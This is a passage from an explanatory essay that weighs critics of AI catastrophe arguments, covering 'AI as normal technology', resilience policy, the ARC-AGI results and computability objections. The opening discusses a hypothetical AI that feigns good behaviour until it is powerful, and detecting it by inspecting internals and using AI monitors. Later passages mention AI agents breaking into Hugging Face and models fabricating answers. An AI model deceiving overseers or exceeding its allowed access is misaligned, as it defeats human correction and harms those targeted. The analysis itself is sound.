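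Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would never reach that point, because its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A smarter system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They consider such deception an important engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

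This view depends on people with AI tools remaining about as capable as AI by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess is already an exception, since a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few important tasks are like chess. As a test, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If many tasks were like chess, human supervisors would mostly approve decisions they could not improve. The AI Futures Project rejects both the dismissal of superintelligence and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

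### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation behind the argument from unequal costs. They think any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is too poorly grounded to guide policy, and point out that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would make catastrophe more or less likely.

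"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But if those measurements had been years away, a 2% chance of impact would have been a good reason to start preparing. There is no agreement on what measurement would settle the question for AI.

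They prefer policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. These include better defences for computer systems, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Most would help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands by requiring licences or banning open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), could make things worse. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Restrictions could also deprive defenders of tools that attackers would get anyway, and shut out independent safety researchers.

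They admit that, conversely, open models and more competition would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would still pursue these policies, but cautiously, and would be ready to change course. Compromise is difficult because some measures that protect against one future increase the danger in the other.

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's case about jobs but not about safety. He argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers cannot foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, so the adoption figures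 are no reason to feel safe from a cyberattack.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition that puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they think restricting AI models can gain at most a few months, because freely available models are only that far behind the best ones. They argue that enforcing a longer delay would take ever more government control over research and publishing. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Courts and the executive branch later lifted those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

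A few months may still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also criticize governments for neglecting resilience, and the US government for taking no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. In that sense they too believe governments are underreacting, though they want a very different response.

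### Is alarm itself the mistake?

Others think alarm about AI is a technology panic. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like human level, but he still compares the danger of extinction to that of an alien landing. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), he calls it "a made-up risk" and blames films for the fear. Films may well have made the idea popular, but Turing and Good arrived at it by thinking about what machines might do, and blaming films doesn't answer their reasoning.

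*Slow Progress Is Taking the Fear Out of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, bases its case against AI fears on the slow pace of change. In it, David Moschella listed twelve fears, from mass unemployment to rogue machines, and judged them greatly exaggerated so far. He thought that machines surpassing humans in general intelligence were a very long way off, if they ever came. His only endnote cites a source accessed on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Moschella saw no need for brakes on AI "at least for now" because he considered the rate of change manageable. His reasoning could also support brakes if that rate became unmanageable.

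False alarms about earlier technologies justify some scepticism, but society has also been slow to respond to real dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself lists garment factories, steamboats, meatpacking and mines as industries in which companies neglected safety to compete until regulation made them pay for it.

Early rules may also entrench large firms. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $5 million licence, but the same cost can put a start-up out of business, so Altman's 2023 request for licences could be suspected of protecting OpenAI. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as Amodei's compute threshold would. An exemption is less help to a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

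The last criticism is that warnings about AI also serve as marketing. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that enthusiasts and those who predict doom both end up proclaiming how powerful its products are. But some of the people giving warnings have given up jobs in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that year, a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* rejected claims of hype, arguing that no laboratory would want such an incident.

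Companies have an interest in sounding powerful, which is a good reason to have outsiders check their claims. People also have motives for believing that AI is an ordinary technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including oliviahelens, would like it to be true.

### Attention to present harms

Another group of critics worries that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. They point to biased decisions about jobs and benefits, surveillance, and poor working conditions, including those of people who label data for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor largely share these priorities. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality and the erosion of a free press matter far more than takeover by machines, because these harms come from people and organisations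 using AI to advance their own interests.

The view that AI is an ordinary technology supports more regulation in some areas. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against premature safety laws does not apply to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, job losses or environmental damage.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether one concern displaces the other in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various harms.

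The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry about AI, at least in the short time after reading a few headlines. The experiments did not cover parliaments, newspapers or research funders, which have limited time and money and may have to neglect one problem to deal with another.

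## The view that present AI will not reach human level

While Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, other critics doubt that laboratories will reach human level with their present methods. These critics accept that a thinking machine is possible, and one of them has founded a company to work towards it. But they think large language models (LLMs) lack something that more data and computing power won't provide. They disagree about what is missing, so a result that weakens one critic's argument may not weaken another's.

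### Learning a new skill

François Chollet, a computer scientist who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it. A machine's skill at chess does little to show that it could learn another game. In 2019 Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. By that standard, a model that passes the bar exam after training on many legal texts may be less intelligent than a child who picks up a card game in two rounds.

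Chollet has revised his opinion of current systems more than once. In a 2024 podcast he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because LLMs drew money away from other approaches, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. That December he wrote that OpenAI's o3 model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had (quoted in Willison, 2024). Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that pretraining, the first stage of training, on masses of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". The last two statements are compatible if o3's new ability came from later training and longer reasoning.

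In spring 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game worlds in which players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. The best models scored below 1%, and Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

The improvement came within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had forecast and that he now expected AGI sooner, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese news report. His statement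 is hard to reconcile with Afifi-Sabet's description of him as steadfast in thinking that LLMs lead nowhere.

Evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as a person needs would count against Chollet's objection, and Astra provided a good part of that evidence. The comparison favours the machine in one respect, because it includes moves within each game but not earlier training. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and may next test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

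ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this does not clearly move the goalposts. In a passage that Willison quotes, Chollet also wrote that passing the first test in the series reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single test can establish that, so critics can keep raising an objection based on this definition however many tests AI systems pass.

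### Keeping what was learned

People also remember what they learn. Developers normally fix a model's connection strengths once training ends, so the model retains what it picks up from a user only while the relevant text is still in its input or in notes it can reread. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years, thinks a coherent long-term assistant built on an LLM will need some form of episodic memory (memory of particular events) and probably continuous updating of the model itself. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he was too optimistic in 2018, when he expected conversational systems with long-term context to be in use by 2025.

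This objection would no longer hold if an assistant became steadily better at a job over six months, as a new employee does, without its developers retraining it. The Astra results fall well short of that, because the test measured learning within a game, which is over fairly quickly. They do show how much memory matters. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

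The objection therefore stands, though it may matter less than it seems. A company can collect its systems' mistakes from thousands of workplaces and use them to train the next version. This is slower than learning on the job, but every copy of the new version benefits.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks LLMs learn from the wrong material. To plan, a machine has to predict the result of each action it might take, which requires what he calls a world model. He argues that text cannot supply one because much of human knowledge has nothing to do with language. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human level as "complete BS" and said that machines with a world model would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data.

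LeCun does not deny that current models are useful or that people will pay for them. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him answering "Absolutely no" when asked whether they would lead to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in that answer, since his company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative and has raised over $1 billion. Gamble is also an investor in the company.

The general form of LeCun's argument would be wrong if an LLM could build a predictive model of an unfamiliar environment and plan with it. Astra appears to have done so in the ARC games. It used its own compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In a separate trial that let it write programs, it produced software for a maze game with moving guards, including a tool that compared its predictions with what happened.

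A turn-based puzzle does not refute LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world, because it has no friction, spilled milk or half-hidden objects. A better test would be a robot that runs on such a model and can work in a kitchen it has never seen. Even then, people might disagree about what the robot had refuted, because companies already train models on pictures and through trial and error as well as on text. A successful system might differ so much from a pure text predictor that LeCun could decline to call it an LLM. Anyone betting on his claim should first agree on what counts as one.

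Brooks has a similar complaint about robots. He distinguishes a machine that responds to its surroundings from one that also has a body whose weight and forces it must manage. He thinks current training methods ignore those forces and treat robots like characters in a video game. In his view, developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He expects robot hands in practical use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

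Brooks calls the popular videos of dancing and somersaulting robots "humanoid robot theater". The robots perform on hard floors and have practised for exactly those conditions. Someone who sees a person somersault can safely assume that the person could also cross a cluttered room, but someone who assumes the same of a robot mistakes a performance for competence. Brooks points out that four-year-olds can open doors with handles they have never seen before, and that a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job apart from lifting the heavier parcels.

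Brooks's objection would weaken if robots could repeatedly get around ordinary homes, with their steps, clutter and narrow gaps, without a human operator. In 2018 he predicted that nobody would demonstrate this before 2026, even in a laboratory. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had done so by mid-2026. He also declared two other predictions correct eighteen months early, saying he is now sure that before 2028 no robot will give elderly people several kinds of physical help or carry parcels from a van through the front door.

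Brooks grades his own predictions, sometimes strictly and sometimes generously. He made one about driverless taxis easier to disprove by counting cars that get remote help from humans as driverless. But he counts LLMs as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning that he had forecast, although LLMs are deep neural networks.

Robot hands matter a great deal for surveys that ask when machines will do every job, but much less for human-level machine intelligence, which covers only cognitive tasks. In 2017 Brooks said that human-level machines were "well over 100 years" away, but he had rewritten the question to ask about machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans. *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017) prints both versions of the question. His answer is not comparable with forecasts that leave consciousness out.

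### Unfamiliar cases

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more concerned with reliability: a system may do well on problems that resemble its training data, or whose answers a computer can check, and still fail unpredictably elsewhere. In 2017 he thought machines might need another 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. He expected this to require techniques "perhaps fairly different" from those of the time.

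In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the model's release, Marcus (2026) accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He wrote that the key question was how robust its new abilities were, which nobody outside OpenAI knew. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. At the end of 2024 he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks, and as far as he knew no AI had yet managed any of them. A list that two opponents agreed on in advance is a fairer test than an impression of the latest model, and success on most of the tasks would count heavily against his view.

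Marcus also claimed vindication, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra was now writing them. This supports his view that such models are useful. But it casts some doubt on the idea that engineers would have to add the symbolic part separately, because Astra seems to have made up its notation as it played. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, so it is too early to say which side the result favours.

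The published evidence on reliability is mixed. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's rate of invented answers on one test fell from 92% to 51%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for unsupervised work. Astra did worse than its predecessor at banking support and at reasoning over long texts. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside evaluators think opaque testing obscures how reliable Astra is. Marcus's objection still holds, but it is narrower than in 2017, when he thought existing techniques could not solve hard problems in language and common sense.

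### What each answer costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a different reason to expect slower progress. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he observes that the usual graphs of the length of tasks AI can complete leave out the cost of the work. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference, the computing a model does to produce an answer, every time somebody uses the model.

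Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ord argues that this helps mainly by letting models use longer reasoning productively, so users must buy more inference to benefit. He also thinks that reinforcement learning improves models little for the amount of computing it uses. If both claims are right, the growth in computing that drove recent progress will have much less effect, and the best systems will remain expensive to run.

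His estimate of those returns comes from two graphs that OpenAI published for its o1 model. With 100 times as much inference, the model's score on a mathematics exam rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in inference therefore added about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning about 15. Gaining 60 points from reinforcement learning alone would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much computing.

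In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts much of this, including the link between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But it doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there were few data points, and a better training method can more than double the slope. The figure is also sensitive to rounding, since the same calculation gives only about 4,300 if the second slope is not rounded down to 15 points.

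Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, because developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

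At such rates, a high initial price only briefly delays the use of a new ability. If AI first does a job at n times the cost of a human worker, and its cost falls by a factor of k each year, it will cost the same as the worker after log n / log k years.

| Initial cost compared with a human | Falling 5-fold a year | Falling 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2 years |
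| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3 years |

Epoch AI warns that the fall in cost could slow, because models below a certain size may never be capable enough. Small models that imitate large ones also tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in practice, so some of the saving may not be real. Cheaper access to last year's abilities does not show that next year's will arrive on time, which was half of Ord's concern.

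Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that half too. It found that the cost of using AI for a task, relative to the cost of hiring a person, had not risen at the limit of what successive leading models could do. Even when it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research explains that a rise in AI's cost can mislead because a person also charges more for a longer job. If the length of the job and the cost of using AI both double, AI is no worse value than before.

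Astra's prices partly support both sides. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra costs about 75% more per task than its predecessor, although OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for each unit of text. So the newest abilities can become more expensive even as models get more efficient. Ord's point is still a good reason to ask what any impressive result cost, but he has not shown that cost will keep AI below human level.

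### More time, and the systems that exist

If a breakthrough has to come first, governments probably have longer to prepare for human-level machines. How much longer depends on which critic is right. Brooks expects no clear successor to today's neural networks to emerge by 2036. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* he estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. LeCun's investors presumably hope for a successor sooner. A new method could also make existing forecasts useless, because it would be hard to predict from the progress of LLMs.

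Several of the critics' objections are also reasons to govern current systems more carefully. Brooks thinks LLMs need to be "boxed in" because their output sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. When he asked ChatGPT for help with a programming problem, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. Similar fabrications in legal briefs have already embarrassed lawyers and judges, and an agent that can act on its mistakes could do much more damage.

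In 2017 Marcus worried more about machines having too much power than about their being too smart. He thinks Astra may be harder to monitor than earlier systems, and doubts that the world is ready for it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence to do so. OpenAI has since abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

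Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects the shift from training compute to inference to affect regulation, possibly profoundly, depending on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or to train further models. A law that applies only above a training-compute threshold, such as the one Amodei proposes, could miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when someone pays to run it for much longer. Regulators would have to test such a model with the largest inference budget a determined user could afford.

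## Whether the brain does anything a machine cannot

Most critics of present methods accept that a machine could one day think as well as a person. A few philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue that no computer could do everything a brain does, or that nobody could ever find the program for it. If they are right, the first premise of the argument that society underreacts to AI progress is false.

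### The argument from physics

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, briefly argued the opposite in June 2025, when the University of Toronto awarded him an honorary degree. According to extracts in Shimabukuro (2025), he said that AI would eventually do everything people can do. He reasoned that "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. The Decoder, a news site about AI, remarked that he relied on intuition rather than technical detail.

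The phrase "biological computer" takes for granted much of what is in dispute. A longer version of the argument doesn't need the brain to resemble a computer:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its cells and chemicals obey the same laws as everything else.
2. The brain affects behaviour by turning inputs into outputs. Signals arrive from the senses and the rest of the body, the brain's internal state changes, and signals go out to the muscles. At each moment, (output, next state) = F(input, present state), where F stands for whatever the brain does.
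3. A computer can calculate any physical process of this kind as accurately as the task requires.
4. A computer with the right program and enough memory could therefore do the same cognitive work.

Someone who believes a non-physical soul steers behaviour will reject the claim that the brain is only a physical system. Strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol all change how people think, as one would expect if thinking is physical, though this doesn't rule out a soul that works through the brain.

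An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, criticises talk of inputs and outputs, arguing that outsiders can rarely explain a program fully from these alone unless its designer tells them what it is meant to do. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to understand the mind by watching behaviour. But the argument about F requires only that F exists, and F includes the brain's internal states.

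The claim about calculation is the most open to doubt. Computer scientists usually discuss it in terms of a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but nobody has proved that it could compute every physical process.

In a 2009 exchange on a New Atlantis blog, a physicist argued that a powerful enough computer can simulate anything that obeys the laws of physics. He pointed out that a jet engine isn't a computer either, yet computers simulate jet engines. The blogger replied that quantum mechanics leaves the matter open because it may be indeterministic. He added that tiny errors in simulating each part of a brain might add up to large differences in behaviour.

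Randomness by itself is a weak objection, since a computer with a source of random numbers can reproduce the odds of each outcome. The point about errors is better, but a difference in behaviour need not be a defect. Neurons are noisy, so a person might choose different words if the same conversation could be run twice, and be no less intelligent the second time. A systematic error would matter, such as leaving out a chemical process that memory depends on.

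A simulated jet engine cannot move an aeroplane, but simulated cognitive work can produce real results because its product is information. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The program writes real music, whether or not the music is any good.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument would still hold if the necessary computer were the size of a planet. It also doesn't predict when such a machine will be built, because knowing that a program exists is very different from finding it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that "flying pigs are also possible in principle". Estimates of the brain's computing power are relevant to feasibility, but even ample computing power would not provide the program.

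AI developers mostly train networks to produce useful outputs rather than trying to copy the brain. This could be easier than simulating a brain, as building aeroplanes was easier than building mechanical birds. It could also be harder, if the brain relies on some trick that training doesn't discover.

The argument also does not show that the machine would be conscious, that is, that it would have experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee, because it concerns what the brain contributes to behaviour. And it covers only cognitive work, whereas Sutskever spoke of everything people do.

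Rapaport defends a more cautious claim, that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI cannot match human cognition. He thinks only a proof could establish that some part of cognition is beyond computation. Such proofs exist for other problems. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Nobody has produced a comparable proof about cognition that experts generally accept. The lack of one is a good reason not to call human-level AI impossible, but it doesn't prove that human-level AI is possible.

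### A large primate brain

The evidence so far suggests that the human brain mostly has more of what other primate brains have, though it could still have some unique organ or process that would be very hard to reproduce.

Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) counted the cells in four men's brains. They dissolved the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei, and counted samples. They found about 86 billion neurons on average, give or take 8 billion, and nearly as many other cells. Both numbers are roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of that size. Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators have used the same method on many other species.

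| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The capybara, a rodent, has a brain that weighs nearly as much as a macaque's but has only a quarter as many neurons. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, while primate neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kg to have as many neurons as a person.

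Four brains are a small sample, and a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected. More neurons also don't always mean more intelligence. The elephant has three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Even the number in the cortex is an imperfect guide, since another group estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons there, more than twice the human figure.

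The cortex also looks similar across regions that do very different jobs. Most of it has six layers, with similar types of cell and similar connections between them. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region performs the same basic operation, and that a region is visual or auditory because of where its inputs come from. The similarity is only approximate. The visual cortex has unusually densely packed neurons, and the motor cortex has hardly any of the layer that receives most sensory input elsewhere. In 2014 Marcus and two colleagues argued that the cortex may use a varied set of building blocks rather than one universal circuit.

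Experiments on ferrets tested Mountcastle's idea more directly. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur (2000) then tested whether such ferrets could see with this part of the brain. They rewired only one hemisphere. Using the normal one, they trained the animals to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the light spout. They stopped after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

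These experiments are good evidence that much of a region's function comes from its input. But they involved few animals, which were operated on before their brains had matured. The ferrets also saw less sharply than normal with the rewired cortex, and its map of angles was less orderly, so the original wiring still mattered.

Language models provide a more recent comparison. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf, Idan Blank and colleagues compared 43 models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. They gave each model the same text, used part of the data to fit a simple formula for predicting brain activity from the model's internal activity, and tested the formula on the rest. In some data sets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting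 brain activity.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in the brains of four epilepsy patients to record brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. The internal activity of Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech, predicted brain activity during new conversations, both when the patients spoke and when they listened.

Some of the earlier scores for how well language models predict brain activity may be misleading. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues noted that brain activity changes slowly, so recordings from neighbouring moments resemble each other. When researchers split such data at random between fitting and testing, a trivial formula based only on closeness in time predicted the activity better than the language models did. Even a sound prediction wouldn't show that the brain and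 the model work in the same way, since two systems that process the same sentence will share some patterns. Language models also learn from far more words than any child hears.

The biological evidence therefore makes it less likely that human intelligence depends on a unique ingredient, but it can't show that artificial networks already have the ingredients they need.

### Gödel's theorem and quantum physics

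An objection about behaviour is that a computer can't do something people can. An objection about experience is that a computer would not feel or understand anything, even if it behaved exactly like a person. Only objections about behaviour bear on capability, because a machine that designed a virus would have done so whether or not it experienced anything.

The best-known mathematical objection starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence, usually called G, that the system can't prove. Roughly, G states that the system can't prove G.

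In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Suppose a person's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some formal system F. The person can see that F's sentence G is true, but F can't prove it. Lucas concludes, "I cannot be F after all" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at length.

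But G is guaranteed to be true only if F is consistent, and F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. To go further than F, the person must know that F is consistent, and nobody could easily know this about a system complicated enough to describe a human mind. People also contradict themselves fairly often. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* recounts that Turing saw the problem in 1948. He wrote that the argument requires a machine that never makes mistakes, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence".

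*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* replies that adding random mistakes to a machine doesn't free it from Gödel's limits. That is true, but Turing's argument doesn't require the machine to escape those limits. He argued that people make mistakes too, so a machine that makes them could still be as intelligent as a person.

*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem. It argues that at least one person can't be both computable and sound, where soundness roughly means never asserting anything false. Someone who thinks people are computable can accept that people are unsound. Even if Lucas or Penrose were right, the limit would apply to mathematical insight. It would take another argument to show that a computer couldn't run a company or write software.

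Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows for human cognition to be a kind of computation, though one that no Turing machine could perform. Penrose doesn't conclude that the mind is supernatural, so he needs a physical process that computers can't calculate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. They think that quantum states in these tubes collapse in a way that physics doesn't yet explain, and that these collapses produce moments of consciousness.

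The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that the warm, wet brain would destroy quantum superpositions within about 10^-13 seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which is still at most a tenth as long as a nerve impulse.

In a 2024 experiment, rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. It doesn't show that they have lasting quantum states, and it certainly doesn't show that computers can't calculate what they do. Penrose's view requires more than ordinary quantum mechanics, because a computer can calculate the predictions of quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly. His view depends on new physics for which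 there is no direct evidence.

### Skill and complexity

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that experienced drivers and carpenters see at once what matters in a situation, without following rules. They can do this because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice. A programmer who tried to write this skill down as rules would need further rules for when to apply each one, and then more rules for those.

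Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, which relied on hand-written rules. Neural networks largely avoid the problem because they learn from examples. Dreyfus later acknowledged this difference, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like human needs and a human body. LeCun and Brooks have similar doubts about present methods. However, a machine can have a body, and people born without limbs still learn to talk and reason. Dreyfus's objection is better as a prediction about what will be hard for machines than as a limit on all machines.

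Guerzhoy discusses a related argument by Fodor. To decide sensibly, people must work out which of the countless things they know are relevant, and doing this perfectly is too hard for any computer. But people don't do it perfectly either. They forget errands and overlook obvious facts, and a machine that made as many mistakes as they do would already be at human level.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue more broadly that no program could reproduce the behaviour of the human mind, because the mind is a complex system. They call a system complex if, among other things, it keeps changing, never settles into equilibrium and depends heavily on context. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which restates their argument, says that faster computers wouldn't help. They would still run algorithms that implement mathematical models, and the mathematics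 available to science can model complex systems only partially and approximately.

The argument's formal core is that complex systems aren't ergodic. A long enough record of an ergodic process shows how it will behave in future, as a million rolls of a die show the odds of the next roll. A language keeps acquiring new words and uses, so an old sample may no longer represent it. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly captures the weather.

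Rapaport (2023), reviewing Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they demand perfection. A driverless car is as good as a human driver if it has no more serious accidents than people do, even without a mathematical guarantee of safety. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only the known types of mathematical model, so they would have to prove that no other type could exist. And the experts they cite on complex systems describe them as algorithmic.

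The comparison with weather suggests another reply. Unlike a forecast, which fails if it doesn't match next week's weather, a human-level machine doesn't have to match any particular person. Like a new colleague, it could say things nobody predicted and still be good at its job.

Language, Landgrebe and Smith's own test case, has become a problem for their argument. According to Rapaport, they treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI, and claim in their book that no adequate sample of training material exists. Language models have since learned from text to hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that this isn't mastery, since the models still make strange mistakes. But they would then need to explain how far such an imperfect model can go, and their argument sets no particular limit.

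### Could anyone find the program?

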